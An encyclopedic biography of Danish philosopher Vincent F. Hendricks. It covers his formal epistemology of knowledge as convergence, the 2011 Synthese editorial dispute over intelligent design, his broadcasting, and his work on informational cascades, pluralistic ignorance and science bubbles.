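# Vincent F. Hendricks: Danish formal epistemologist and founder of the Center for Information and Bubble Studies

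## Education and the logic of knowledge, 1991 to 2009

Vincent Fella Hendricks (born 1970) is a Danish philosopher and logician. He is professor of formal philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, where he also directs the Center for Information and Bubble Studies. His early work is a technical study of what it takes to know something. He later turned to how groups, markets and online platforms mishandle information.

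Hendricks studied philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, whose published CV for him lists a first examination in 1991, a master's-level degree (cand.phil.) in 1993 and a PhD in 1997. He stayed on as assistant professor from 1998 to 2000, then moved to Roskilde University to teach logic and the theory of knowledge. Roskilde promoted him to associate professor in 2001 and to professor of formal philosophy in 2006. In 2004 he earned the dr.phil., a higher Danish doctorate, at Aalborg University. He returned to Copenhagen as a professor in 2009, by which time he was also editing the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

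### Two kinds of logic for one question

Formal epistemology is the study of knowledge and belief using logic, probability, computability theory and decision theory. In *Agency and Interaction in Formal Epistemology*, a set of lecture slides, Hendricks (2010) dates the label to the late 1990s, though he counts Rudolf Carnap, W. V. Quine and David Lewis among those who did such work earlier. According to Horacio Arló-Costa's review of *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, logicians and theorists of knowledge worked closely together from about 1962 to 1983 and then drifted apart for most of two decades. Hendricks spent much of his early career trying to bring the two groups back together.

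He took one of his tools from epistemic logic, the logic of statements of the form "agent a knows that p", which logicians write Kp when it is clear who the agent is. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka shaped the field with *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), where he described knowledge by the scenarios it leaves open. Suppose Zoë is in the kitchen, the living room or the garden. Someone who looks out and finds the garden empty can rule out that scenario, and now knows that Zoë is indoors, because she is indoors in every remaining scenario. An "accessibility relation" specifies which scenarios an agent in a given scenario cannot rule out. The properties of this relation determine the laws of knowledge. For instance, if every scenario is accessible from itself, then whatever the agent knows is true.

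In *Where's the Bridge?* (2006), Hendricks and the philosopher John Symons complain that the agent does almost nothing in this picture. The letter "a" merely labels an accessibility relation, and there is "nothing particularly epistemic about being indices". They want to know how an agent has to behave to gain knowledge of a given strength. Real inquirers read data, change their minds, remember or forget, and follow rules of method. Hendricks calls such agents "active agents".

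He described their activity with ideas borrowed from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of which questions a method can answer correctly from a growing stream of data. A method here is just a rule that takes the data so far and returns a conjecture. Kevin Kelly of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the field's main figures and a co-author of Hendricks, takes the field's outlook from computer science. In this view, a procedure is justified by a proof that no other procedure could do better.

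That standard differs from the one in confirmation theory, which deals with how evidence supports a hypothesis. Early confirmation theorists such as Carl Hempel did not ask whether that support ever leads to the right hypothesis. Hendricks (2003) points out in *Assessment and discovery in the limit of scientific inquiry* that, on their terms, a scientist could go on confirming forever without getting any closer to the correct answer.

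### A stream of digits

An imaginary machine prints an endless row of digits, each a 0 or a 1. The hypothesis H is that every digit is 0. One method is to conjecture H until a 1 appears, and "not H" from then on.

If the first 1 in the row is in the 4,000th place, the method gives the wrong answer 3,999 times and the right one from then on. If the row has no 1, the method is right from the first digit. Both are cases of convergence in the limit, which means that a method settles on the right answer at some point and never changes it, though it may never be possible to tell that it has settled.

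No method can also signal, without risk of error, that H is true. On a row of nothing but zeros, it would have to signal at some point, say after a million digits. But a row with a million zeros followed by a 1 is identical up to that point, so the method would signal there too, even though H is false. The same problem arises with any other number in place of a million. A single 1 refutes H with certainty, but if H is true, no finite amount of data proves it.

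In *Limiting Skepticism*, Hendricks and Symons (2011) give the same example with ravens, and compare the bold rule with a cautious one that returns only what the data entail. Once a white raven is observed, both rules correctly reject "all ravens are black". If every raven is black, however, the bold rule gives the right answer after the first bird while the cautious rule never gives one, so an inquirer who refuses to risk error gives up some truths.

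### Reliable belief revision

Hendricks first applied this machinery to the dominant theory of belief revision, known as AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a belief state as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. An agent can add a sentence, give one up, or accept one that conflicts with its existing beliefs and revise those beliefs to restore consistency. The AGM axioms set conditions for making these changes rationally, with the aim of keeping as many of the old beliefs as possible.

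That guiding thought does not involve truth, so an agent could always follow it and still be wrong. Kelly, Schulte and Hendricks (1997) therefore treated AGM revision as a learning method and asked how reliably it leads to the truth. Their chapter, *Reliable Belief Revision*, came from a logic congress held in Florence in 1995. In *The Convergence of Scientific Knowledge*, Hendricks (2001) describes his PhD thesis, *Epistemology, Methodology and Reliability*, as also studying how reliably the AGM axioms perform, and as taking first steps towards a theory of knowledge as convergence.

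In later work of his own, after the 1997 chapter, Kelly found that the worry was justified for some proposed revision rules. Rules built on the strictest ideas of minimal change suffer from what Kelly calls inductive amnesia, which means that an agent who follows them can predict the future only if it cannot remember the past. A rule can seem reasonable at each step and still keep an agent from the truth in the long run.

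### Knowledge as convergence

*The Convergence of Scientific Knowledge* takes up the other half of the thesis. Hendricks proposes that if inquiry does converge, then convergence is a good description of what scientific knowledge is, and that realists and anti-realists about science can both accept this description. He does not claim that science is converging on the truth. In the preface, he plays down the debt to learning theory, writing that the book uses a few of its concepts to study problems in logic and has "virtually nothing to do with" learning problems as such.

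Hendricks called the framework modal operator theory, and later modal operator epistemology. It combines the logics of necessity, time and knowledge with formal learning theory. *Active Agents* (2003), a survey article by Hendricks, presents a version that he developed with the Danish philosopher Stig Andur Pedersen. The 2010 slides set out the definitions compactly.

A possible world is a pair (ε, n), where ε is an endless stream of data, coded as natural numbers, and n is the moment that inquiry has reached. The agent has seen only the first n items, written ε|n. Many streams begin with those same items and then go different ways; together they form a fan that opens out from the present, and the fan is the agent's background knowledge. A hypothesis h is a set of worlds. A discovery method δ takes a finite run of data and returns a hypothesis. An agent who uses δ knows h in the world (ε,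 n) when two conditions hold:

- **Truth:** h is true in (ε, n) and stays true at every later moment of the stream ε.
- **Stability:** from n onwards, on every stream in the fan, whatever δ conjectures entails h. In symbols, δ(τ|n′) ⊆ h for every n′ ≥ n and every stream τ that begins with ε|n.

Justification, the traditional third ingredient of knowledge next to truth and belief, does not appear. The steady behaviour of the method takes its place.

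Hendricks also defines assessment methods, which take data and a hypothesis and return 1 for true or 0 for false. He proves that an agent does as well with an assessment method as with a discovery method. Any discovery method can be converted into an assessment method that returns 1 exactly when the discovered conjecture entails the hypothesis. If the discovery method settles on the hypothesis, the assessment method settles on 1. A similar construction converts assessment methods into discovery methods.

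Logicians can prove which axioms knowledge obeys under this definition. In earlier epistemic logic, they took the axioms from intuition or from the properties they chose for the accessibility relation.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | If knowledge is convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kp → p | What one knows is true | Holds |
| K | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | Knowledge extends along known implications | Holds |
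| 4 | Kp → KKp | Whoever knows, knows that they know | Can hold, under conditions on the method |
| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Whoever does not know, knows that they do not | Cannot hold |

For discovery methods, the top two rows follow almost immediately. Axiom T is part of the truth condition, and K holds because if every conjecture from now on entails both p and "if p then q", it also entails q. This has a drawback that epistemic logicians have long known about, which Hendricks and Symons call logical omniscience in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Logic*: the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, as no human being does. Giving the agent a discovery method does not remove this idealisation, because hypotheses are still sets of worlds and a conjecture brings all its consequences with it.

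Whether axiom 4 holds depends on how the agent conducts inquiry. To know that it knows p, an agent needs a method whose conjectures entail "I know p", not only p. Hendricks states as a general theorem that knowledge as convergence obeys T, K and 4, which together form the system S4, if and only if the method meets certain constraints. The constraints he studies include perfect memory, consistency and infallibility, which means that the method never goes beyond what the data entail.

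This seems odd at first, since the bell in the digit example could never ring safely. William James thought that nobody could know infallibly when they had reached the right answer, and the learning theorists Eric Martin and Daniel Osherson agree. In the 2011 article, Hendricks and Symons reply by distinguishing two readings of axiom 4. On the usual reading, an agent knows p and knows that it knows p at the same moment. On theirs, the agent first converges to p and later converges to the fact that it knows p. They defend only the second reading, which is weaker than the principle philosophers usually argue about. It is compatible with James's point because the agent may not know that it has succeeded at the moment it does.

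Axiom 5 fails because of the truth condition. To know "I do not know p" in Hendricks's sense, an agent needs that sentence to be true now and at every later moment. But an agent who has not yet converged to p may do so later, which would make the sentence false, so the agent cannot now know that they do not know p.

The stability condition causes problems even in the examples most often used to illustrate the framework. In the row of digits, an agent may have seen five zeros when H is true and the bold method has already settled on H for good. The fan still contains a stream that runs 000001, and on that stream the method correctly drops H. The stability condition therefore fails, and it fails after any number of zeros, so the agent never knows H even though the method has converged to it. A method that stubbornly kept conjecturing H after seeing a 1 would satisfy the condition. To credit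 the sensible agent with knowledge, one has to shrink the fan by leaving out the streams in which a 1 turns up later. The 2011 definition allows this because it requires the agent to converge only in the worlds that one's "choice of forcing clause" lets in, but whether the agent knows H then depends on that choice.

### Forcing and the sceptic

Hendricks made his case to philosophers outside logic in *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* (2006), whose theme is forcing. The sceptic argues that nobody who knows something could be wrong about it, that one can always imagine being wrong (a demon deceives us, or we are brains in vats), and that therefore nobody knows anything. Hendricks holds that every workable theory of knowledge answers this argument by forcing, which means treating some possibilities of error as irrelevant and requiring the knower to eliminate only the rest. He borrowed the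 term from set theory, where Paul Cohen used forcing in the 1960s to build models with properties chosen in advance.

Theories differ in which possibilities they treat as relevant. For Alvin Goldman, the relevant ones are those the knower could not tell apart by perception. Robert Nozick counts only worlds close to the actual one, so a demon world is too remote to matter. For David Lewis, relevance depends on the conversation, so a possibility that one may properly ignore over breakfast can become relevant in a philosophy seminar. Epistemic logicians sort possibilities with the accessibility relation. Hendricks and Symons observe that the axioms measure how much a theory forces, since stronger knowledge requires stronger assumptions about what the agent may ignore. An agent who satisfies T and K may know something without knowing that it does. Axiom 4 rules this out. Axiom 5 adds that the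 agent always knows exactly what it does not know, like a database that treats whatever it does not contain as unknown. Hendricks and Symons describe this as "shutting the world down", which leaves no room for the sceptic.

The comparison exposes a problem in Nozick's account of knowledge. On his account, someone knows that all ravens are black only if they would not now believe it if it were false. But if there were a single white raven in some unvisited forest, the evidence so far could be the same, and so could the belief. Considering only nearby worlds rules out the demon but does not solve the ordinary problem of induction. Hendricks and Symons attribute this to a hidden demand that inquiry end in certainty, and recommend convergence in the limit instead.

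Arló-Costa called the book very useful but objected to its unifying scheme. Hendricks compares the theories by presenting each as a way of excluding possible worlds, but they do not all exclude the same kind of thing. Lewis's possibilities are richer than ordinary worlds because they include the knower's own evidence and point of view. The "model sets" Hintikka used in 1962 are poorer, because they are partial descriptions, whereas a possible world settles everything. In a language with three basic sentences P, Q and R, the set that contains only P already counts as a model set, though it leaves Q and R open.

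Arló-Costa shows that the difference between partial descriptions and complete worlds has logical consequences. Hintikka's relation between states is not symmetric. My knowing more than I do is compatible with what I know now, but the extra knowledge might exclude things that are still possible as far as I know now. Once complete worlds replace partial descriptions, the relation can be made symmetric, and the reason for Hintikka's asymmetry is no longer apparent. Partial states also allow other ways of dealing with logical omniscience.

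Hendricks does not seem to have answered the review in print. In *Where's the Bridge?*, published the same year as the book, he and Symons mention that Hintikka's key notion was the model set, and they quote his jibe that talk of possible worlds is "intellectual megalomania". But they treat the two approaches side by side without asking what changes between them. The objection seems to refute the claim that the theories differ only in how they set a single parameter. The book's central idea survives, because Arló-Costa allows that one mechanism of exclusion may be at work everywhere.

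Forcing may also fail to answer the sceptic at all. Hendricks and Symons acknowledge that epistemic logic "assumes that the skeptic has been defeated" and then shows how one has to model knowledge. A sceptic can accept this and still ask what justifies the assumption.

*Limiting Skepticism* attempts a direct reply to the sceptic. It argues that even a sceptic granted the weak standard of convergence in the limit and a method that never errs would have to converge to "I know that I do not know" to establish that knowledge is impossible. That requires axiom 5, which fails. So sceptics can never come to know that they do not know, although people who have knowledge can eventually come to know that they have it. Imagining a cursed world in which everyone is always wrong does not help the sceptic, who must then join the inquiry to show that the actual world is the cursed one.

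The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already complained that results about the limit are little comfort to people who want true beliefs within a human lifetime. Hendricks and Symons answer that scepticism is a thesis about whether knowledge is possible, and that its truth cannot depend on how soon humanity dies out. This is a fair reply to the sceptic, but it doesn't help a scientist who has to decide this year which theory to rely on.

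Their argument also works best against a sceptic who asserts something. The ancient Academics, as Sextus Empiricus reports them, declared that nothing can be known, and the theorem applies to that claim. Sextus himself made no such claim and thought it possible that some things can be known. Hendricks and Symons reply that a sceptic who falls silent can no longer raise doubts and, by speaking up, would return to inquiry. But someone who suspends judgement while continuing to inquire has asserted nothing for them to refute.

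## Journal editor and broadcaster, 2003 to 2016

While developing this theory of knowledge, Hendricks edited a journal and several book series in the same field. His CV at the University of Copenhagen lists him as editor-in-chief of the book series *Synthese Library* from 2003 to 2013 and of the journal *Synthese* from 2005 to 2015. He also presented philosophy, science and debate on Danish television and radio.

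### *Synthese* and the book series

*Synthese* is a monthly philosophy journal founded in 1936. Its name is Dutch for "synthesis", and its founders hoped to show how the specialised sciences are connected. Jaakko Hintikka, whose epistemic logic Hendricks built on, edited it from 1965 to 2002. The journal publishes work on knowledge, scientific method and the foundations of logic and mathematics. Wuhan University Library's *SYNTHESE*, a copy of the publisher's information page from Hendricks's Roskilde years, also lists the ethics, history and sociology of science among the journal's subjects, as far as they matter to current work.

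Hendricks shared the post with Johan van Benthem, a logician at the University of Amsterdam, and John Symons, Hendricks's co-author on forcing and scepticism, who was then at the University of Texas at El Paso. The three editors-in-chief were responsible for everything the journal printed, including special issues, which guest editors assembled after the editors-in-chief had accepted a proposal. Ordinary submissions went through double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not learn each other's names.

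The three also edited the papers from a *Synthese* conference on David Lewis, which appeared in 2013 as volume 190, issue 4 of the journal. Hendricks helped organise another conference, on epistemology and economics, at Columbia University in New York in April 2010. A Columbia philosopher writing in *The Reasoner* describes him as a regular visitor to the university. Economics soon became a large part of his work.

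*Synthese Library* publishes books on the same subjects as the journal. The "5 Questions" books, from the small press Automatic Press / VIP, are less formal. In each book, prominent researchers in one field answer the same five questions. Hendricks and Symons edited the first, *Formal Philosophy*, in 2005. Hendricks edited later volumes on game theory, the philosophy of mathematics, epistemology, probability and epistemic logic, mostly with a co-editor from the field. He edited *Game Theory* (2007) with Pelle G. Hansen, with whom he later wrote about information and crowds, and *Epistemology* (2008) with Duncan Pritchard.

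### The dispute over "Evolution and Its Rivals"

Intelligent design is the claim that a designing intelligence explains some features of living things better than evolution does. Its supporters have tried to get it taught in American schools, while its critics regard it as a form of creationism. Glenn Branch and James Fetzer guest-edited a special issue of *Synthese* on the controversy. Branch was the deputy head of the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that campaigns for schools to teach evolution. Fetzer, a retired philosopher of science, had co-edited *Synthese* in the 1990s and had already guest-edited six special issues.

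The articles went online in 2009, well before the printed issue. There were complaints about one of them, "The Non-Epistemology of Intelligent Design" by Barbara Forrest, a philosopher at Southeastern Louisiana University. Forrest mainly criticised Francis Beckwith of Baylor University, who had argued that American public schools could constitutionally teach intelligent design. Beckwith had once been a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the intelligent design movement's best-known organisation. He objected that the article consisted almost entirely of personal attacks, misreadings and digressions about his religious life, and wrote that he had become openly critical of intelligent design over the years.

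Branch and Fetzer gave their side in an open letter of April 2011, which John Wilkins, a contributor to the issue, published on his blog Evolving Thoughts in the post *Did Synthese bow to Intelligent Design pressure* (2011). They wrote that friends of Beckwith had complained to the editors-in-chief, and that one had called Forrest's article libellous. The editors-in-chief discussed the matter with Fetzer, who understood them to have agreed that Beckwith could reply in a later issue and that the special issue would stay as it was.

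In September 2010, however, van Benthem and Hendricks wrote to Forrest without including Symons or the guest editors. According to Forrest's account on the Freedom of Research website, they would print a general editorial on the journal's standards of debate unless Forrest revised the article to make its tone more "neutral". The article had by then been public for seventeen months. Fetzer protested, and in November, according to the guest editors, Symons, the third editor-in-chief, assured them that there would be no revision and no editorial.

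The digital issue, dated January 2011, had no such note, but the printed issue did. In two paragraphs at the front, van Benthem, Hendricks and Symons wrote that the tone of some papers made it hard to tell dispassionate discussion from "disqualification of a targeted author or group". They regretted that the issue did not consistently meet the usual standards of politeness and respect. They did not name any of the papers. Beckwith wrote in *Synthese Disclaimer Published*, on Patheos, that he was "honored", and cited the disclaimer in his published reply to Forrest.

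Four days after Wilkins posted the guest editors' letter, Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago with a widely read blog, called on philosophers to boycott *Synthese* by not submitting papers or refereeing for it until the journal's editors made amends. Leiter thought the editors had misjudged how to relieve the pressure on them. He told Inside Higher Ed that he did not suspect them of malice or of secretly favouring intelligent design.

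The editors-in-chief first answered in a few sentences, which Leiter Reports' *Branch and Fetzer Reply to the EICs of Synthese* (2011) reproduces. They wrote that any neutral reader could find unacceptable language in several articles, and that they had not restricted content. Symons, speaking for himself, denied that the editors-in-chief had "caved" to the intelligent design lobby or to threats of lawsuits. He blamed them, rather than the guest editors, for letting the language into print.

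Leiter then started a petition asking the editors to apologise, retract the disclaimer and disclose any legal threats. Forrest counts 468 signatories. One was the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, a member of the journal's advisory board. Aldo Antonelli, a logician at the University of California, Davis, decided to sign after noticing that *Synthese* had received and accepted Beckwith's reply on the same day. He inferred in Leiter Reports' *Another Reason to Support the Petition to the Synthese EICs* (2011) that the journal had not had the reply properly refereed.

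The editors-in-chief replied to the petition in May. They posted their letter as an image, so Wesley Elsberry, another contributor to the special issue, typed it out in *The Synthese Editors-in-Chief Respond to a Petition* on The Austringer. He puts the number of petition signatories at 470. He also notes that the web page's metadata named Hendricks as its author, though all three editors had signed the letter.

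In the letter they made several points in their defence:

- No Christian philosopher had threatened them with legal action. A member of the public had called the whole issue "scurrilous and libelous", but they did not regard that as a threat, and it came after their first contacts with Beckwith.
- They had received other messages that they did take seriously as legal threats, and these limited what they could say in public.
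- They had agreed on the disclaimer, in consultation with the publisher, because of offending language in two papers.
- The guest editors had seen only the earlier stages of their discussions. The editors-in-chief had been "unable to properly communicate" the later ones.

They added that the disclaimer did not endorse intelligent design. They suspended new special issues and promised better procedures, but did not apologise or retract the disclaimer.

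Philosophers argued about the reply in Leiter Reports' *Synthese* (2011). Leiter quoted an earlier argument by Hilary Kornblith, an epistemologist at the University of Massachusetts. Kornblith argued that an editor who dislikes a paper's tone can ask for changes or reject it, but an editor who accepts it should keep any remaining doubts private. He added that leaving out names makes matters worse, because a general remark puts every contributor under suspicion.

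Frank Veltman and Martin Stokhof, colleagues of van Benthem in Amsterdam, defended the editors against what they called a "witch hunt". They held that no journal can allow ad hominem arguments, and that the editors had noticed one too late and tried to make amends. They doubted that anyone would have been so upset if the issue had been about the problem of induction. Leiter denied that Forrest had made an ad hominem argument, saying that the article was partly a history of a movement and had to discuss one of its main advocates. Elsberry replied that he would have objected whatever the topic.

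Kornblith's argument is better because it holds even if Forrest's tone was as bad as the editors thought. An editor who discovers a fault too late might fairly print a note about that paper. These editors printed a note about "some of the papers" and later put the number at two, so by their own count they had cast doubt on the other contributors without cause.

It is harder to judge how far outside pressure influenced the editors. The *New York Times* reported on the dispute on 13 May, and Forrest took the report to confirm that the Christian philosophers Alvin Plantinga and Kelly James Clark had also criticised the article. Clark replied on Leiter's blog that he had not been a friend of Beckwith's at the time and that he rejected intelligent design. Complaints evidently led the editors to look again at an article that was already online, but Symons's denial could still be true, since a complaint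 can be about a real fault. In the May letter, the editors did not say who had made the serious legal threats or whether the threats came before the disclaimer, and they did not identify the second paper. Fetzer guessed that it was Robert Pennock's and insisted that neither guest editor had heard any concern about it at the time.

Only 20 per cent of respondents to a poll on Leiter's blog were ready to join the boycott, according to It's Only Theory's *How to Break the Synthese Stalemate* (2011). In November 2011 *Synthese* announced new procedures for special issues and a change of editors. Symons stepped down after ten years and van Benthem became chair of the advisory board. Hendricks stayed on, and Otávio Bueno and the computer scientist Wiebe van der Hoek joined him. In M-Phi's *Editorial changes for Synthese* (2011), a philosopher welcomed the changes but still found many of the important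 questions "frustratingly unanswered".

In 2012, the new team began requiring guest editors of special issues to get the editors-in-chief's approval for the articles they accepted. One guest editor failed to send in an article for approval, and a second controversy followed its publication. In January 2016, after Hendricks's term had ended, the editors announced in Daily Nous' *Statement from Synthese Editors / Moratorium on Special Issues* (2016) that they were again suspending new special issues.

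In February 2012 some philosophers criticised Hendricks for photographs on a course web page that showed young women in sexualised school uniforms in a classroom. The pictures were taken for a charity drive by the Danish organisation Youmeshopping. Hendricks removed them and apologised.

### Philosophy on the air

The University of Copenhagen lists eight programmes that Hendricks hosted and helped to plan. On DR2, a television channel of the public broadcaster DR, he led the debate series *Kontrovers* and presented *Gal eller genial* ("Mad or brilliant"), about Danish patents and inventions. He also presented *Faglitteratur* ("Non-fiction") on DR's radio station P1 and *#Nethaderne*, a documentary series about online hatred, on the commercial channel TV3.

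His series on philosophy itself, *Tankens magt* ("The power of thought"), ran on the smaller channel dk4. Hendricks and Steen W. Pedersen edited the companion book, *Et spadestik dybere* (2008, roughly "Digging a little deeper"), and everyone who had appeared in the first ten programmes contributed. The book introduces ten philosophical disciplines, so the series was probably an introduction to philosophy in which specialists explained their own fields. That is close to the idea of the "5 Questions" books, but for viewers with no training in philosophy.

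He took a more personal approach in *Vincent vender virkeligheden* ("Vincent turns reality around"), a series of television columns on dk4. In 2009 he published a collection of them, described in its subtitle as "30.1 columns" of philosophy cutting across subjects, and by 2013 he had published two more volumes of columns. He and the philosopher Frederik Stjernfelt also wrote *Tal en tanke* (2007), about clarity and nonsense in thought and communication. In these books and columns, Hendricks treats philosophy as a practical skill that people can use outside academia to tell good arguments from bad ones.

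### Prizes

*Choice*, an American magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, named *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology* an Outstanding Academic Title. The university's records give both 2006 and 2009 as the year of the award.

In January 2008 Denmark's science minister and Crown Princess Mary presented Hendricks with the ministry's Elite Research Prize, worth 1 million kroner. That September the Roskilde music festival gave him its own elite research prize of 25,000 kroner. He also hosted a documentary series on dk4 called *Eliteforskerne* ("The elite researchers").

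DR awarded Hendricks the Rosenkjær Prize in November 2016. The prize goes to people who make difficult subjects accessible to a general audience, which he had been doing for years on DR's channels and elsewhere.

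## From infostorms to a research centre on bubbles, 2011 to 2020

Hendricks's early work considers a lone inquirer who faces a stream of data. Around 2010 he began studying people who also learn from one another, and who may go wrong together even though each reasons well. In *Knowledge Transmissibility and Pluralistic Ignorance* (2010), he used formal epistemology to show how a group whose members all have an excuse to stay ignorant could overcome that ignorance if knowledge passes between them.

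Hendricks then co-wrote two books in Danish. He wrote *Oplysningens blinde vinkler* (2011) with Pelle G. Hansen, a behavioural researcher at Roskilde University. The title means "the blind spots of enlightenment", though *oplysning* can also mean "information". *Nedtur!* ("Downturn!", 2012), with Jan Lundorff Rasmussen, is a philosophical treatment of the financial crisis. Hendricks and Hansen next wrote *Infostorms* in English. It came out in February 2014, and a much expanded second edition followed two years later.

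In *Infostorms*, Hendricks and Hansen (2016) define an infostorm as the result of information spreading through likes, ratings and shares "without tracking the truth". They distinguish information from knowledge, which they summarise as "reliable process + true information". A crowd that happens to be right about something therefore does not know it if the same process could easily have led to a falsehood. Hendricks's theory of knowledge as convergence included a similar requirement for an inquirer's method.

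The second edition opens with an experiment that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published in *Science* in 2013. On a website where users rate each other's comments, the researchers gave some new comments one fake upvote, gave others one fake downvote and left the rest alone. They followed 101,281 comments over five months. Compared with untouched comments, a fake upvote made the first reader 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25 per cent on average.

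Hendricks and Hansen go further and claim that modern technology has made herding worse than ever. In *Weathering the infostorm*, a review of the first edition, Simon D'Alfonso noted that the book contains no detailed study of how technology causes infostorms. The voting experiment only partly fills this gap because it has no offline comparison group. It also cannot show that the fake votes led anyone away from the truth, since a comment has no correct rating.

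### How a cascade starts

An informational cascade is a run of choices in which each person reasonably copies earlier people and ignores their own evidence. The model comes from economics. Abhijit Banerjee published one version in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who coined the term, independently published another that year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, defines a cascade as a situation in which someone who observes others would choose the same action whatever their own private signal.

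*Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) works through an example that economists designed for the laboratory. An experimenter tosses a coin to choose one of two urns. The white urn contains two white balls and one black, and the black urn two black balls and one white. People enter the room one at a time, draw a ball, look at it, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Later people hear these guesses but don't see the balls that others drew. Each correct guess earns a reward, so nobody has a reason to mislead the others.

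A ball's colour matches the urn's with probability 2/3, so each white ball doubles the odds on the white urn and each black ball halves them.

1. The first person guesses the colour they drew, which tells everyone what it was.
2. If the second person draws the same colour, say white, the odds on the white urn are 4 to 1. If the colours differ, the evidence is balanced, and the model assumes that people then go by their own ball. Either way, the second guess also reveals a ball.
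3. Suppose that the first two people both guessed white and the third draws black. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, which still favours white. The third person should guess white whichever ball they drew, so their guess tells the others nothing.
4. The fourth person has the same public evidence as the third, and so does everyone after them. They all guess white.

The first two people are both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both right with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their guesses cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. A cascade has begun by the end of the third pair in about 91 per cent of cases. The probability that a cascade is wrong is (1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

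| Basis for the guess | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|
| One person's own ball | 33% |
| A cascade of any length | 20% |
| The majority colour of 11 balls that everyone can see | 12% |
| The majority colour of 101 balls that everyone can see | Under 0.1% |

Each person therefore does better by copying than by relying on their own ball. But a cascade of a thousand people rests on no more evidence than two matching balls, because the information in the later draws goes unused.

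This also makes a cascade fragile. If one person in a white cascade shows the others a black ball, the public odds drop to 2 to 1. The next person who draws black then has even odds and goes by their own ball, so guesses carry information again. Hendricks and his co-authors call an intervention that breaks a cascade an "info-bomb".

*Infostorms* ends with advice on avoiding such traps, but advice may not always help. Baltag and colleagues prove that a cascade can form even among ideal reasoners who know all about cascades and can reason about what everyone else is thinking. In the urn example, warning people changes nothing because copying remains their best choice. Letting them see each other's evidence would solve the problem.

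### Worried in private

People in a cascade come to believe what the crowd seems to believe, whereas people in pluralistic ignorance keep their own view but are wrong about everyone else's. Most people in the group privately reject something but assume that the others accept it, so they all go along with it, like the crowd in "The Emperor's New Clothes". Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen argue in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance* (2014) that this, too, can arise in groups of perfectly rational people.

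Hendricks applied the idea to climate change with Esther Michelsen Kjeldahl. CleanTechnica's *You Are Not Alone With Your Concerns About Climate Change* (2018) cites a 2017 Eurobarometer survey in which 78 per cent of Danes called climate change a "very serious problem". Yet this concern seemed to have little effect on how they lived. In *The sense of social influence* (2018), Michelsen Kjeldahl and Hendricks propose that people underestimate how much others worry, and that this may keep them from acting together. A worried person sees the neighbours carrying on as usual, concludes that they are not worried, and carries on too, so the neighbours draw the same conclusion about that person. Michelsen Kjeldahl and Hendricks compare this with the social pressure that leads some parents to seek exemptions from childhood vaccination.

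Later research supports the diagnosis, but suggests that correcting people's beliefs about others may do little. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, published in 2025, reports a study of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 per cent (Indonesia) and 20.8 per cent (Brazil). Telling them the true figure was "largely ineffective". It may have made them more willing to voice their opinion, but the estimated effect was tiny and could have been zero.

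If false beliefs about others were the main obstacle to action, correcting them should have had more effect. People may know that others are worried and still leave it to them to act. D'Alfonso had made a similar point in a review of *Infostorms*, that explaining what a group does may require more than an account of what its members know.

### Science as a market

Hendricks uses cascades and pluralistic ignorance again in his account of bubbles, which he first worked out in detail for research funding. In *Science Bubbles* (2014), he and the Copenhagen philosopher of science David Budtz Pedersen argue that fashions in funding and management can turn science into "something like a bubble economy".

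They name two conditions for a bubble, and Hendricks explains them in the University of Copenhagen's *Research funding has become prone to bubble formation* (2013). In finance, there is too much money for too few assets, and there are speculators. In science, the money is research grants, and the speculators are researchers who choose fashionable topics to attract them. Researchers may privately doubt a programme but assume that everyone else believes in it. They may also ignore their own judgement and copy those before them, publishing in the same journals and applying for the same kinds of project. Hendricks calls this a "lemming effect". Universities encourage it by rewarding publications in prestigious journals.

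Their main example is neuroscience. The European Commission was backing the Human Brain Project, which aimed to build a "supercomputer replica of the human brain", and President Obama had endorsed a billion-dollar project to map brain activity. In *Neuroscience risks being the next science research bubble*, Hendricks (2014) puts the European award at €1 billion, though the university had announced €500 million a year earlier. He notes the spread of fields such as neuromarketing and neuroethics, and quotes Henry Markram, who led the European project, as saying that with such a replica "anything is possible". He also cites studies in which people found psychological explanations more convincing when they included neuroscience, even if the neuroscience was irrelevant.

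Budtz Pedersen (2014), in *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding*, adds figures on how reliable the results were. A review of neuroscience studies had found that on average they would detect a genuine effect only about 20 per cent of the time. Studies this weak also tend to overestimate the effects they find. In cancer research, a drug company had reproduced only 6 of 53 landmark studies, and another team had reproduced about a quarter of 67 published results.

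The replication figures do not come from neuroscience, so they suggest a problem across much of science rather than a bubble in one field. Even the 20 per cent figure shows only that many findings were unreliable. Showing that neuroscience was overvalued would require an estimate of what the research was worth, which the authors do not give. They call it only a "potential" bubble.

Budtz Pedersen's list of fields with massive investment and tremendous expectations also includes graphene, big data and artificial intelligence. AI research has made enormous progress since 2014, so heavy funding and excited promises are poor evidence of a bubble by themselves. He recommends that funders diversify their risks, as investors do, by giving different teams reasons to pursue different theories. Funders could do this without spotting bubbles in advance.

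### The Center for Information and Bubble Studies

In early 2015 the Carlsberg Foundation, which funds research in Denmark, gave Hendricks €1.92 million, or about 14.5 million kroner, to set up a centre for such work. He and Hansen write in the second edition of *Infostorms* that the decision owed much to the research agenda in the first edition. The Center for Information and Bubble Studies (CIBS) started in autumn 2015 at the University of Copenhagen's Faculty of Humanities, with funding for five years.

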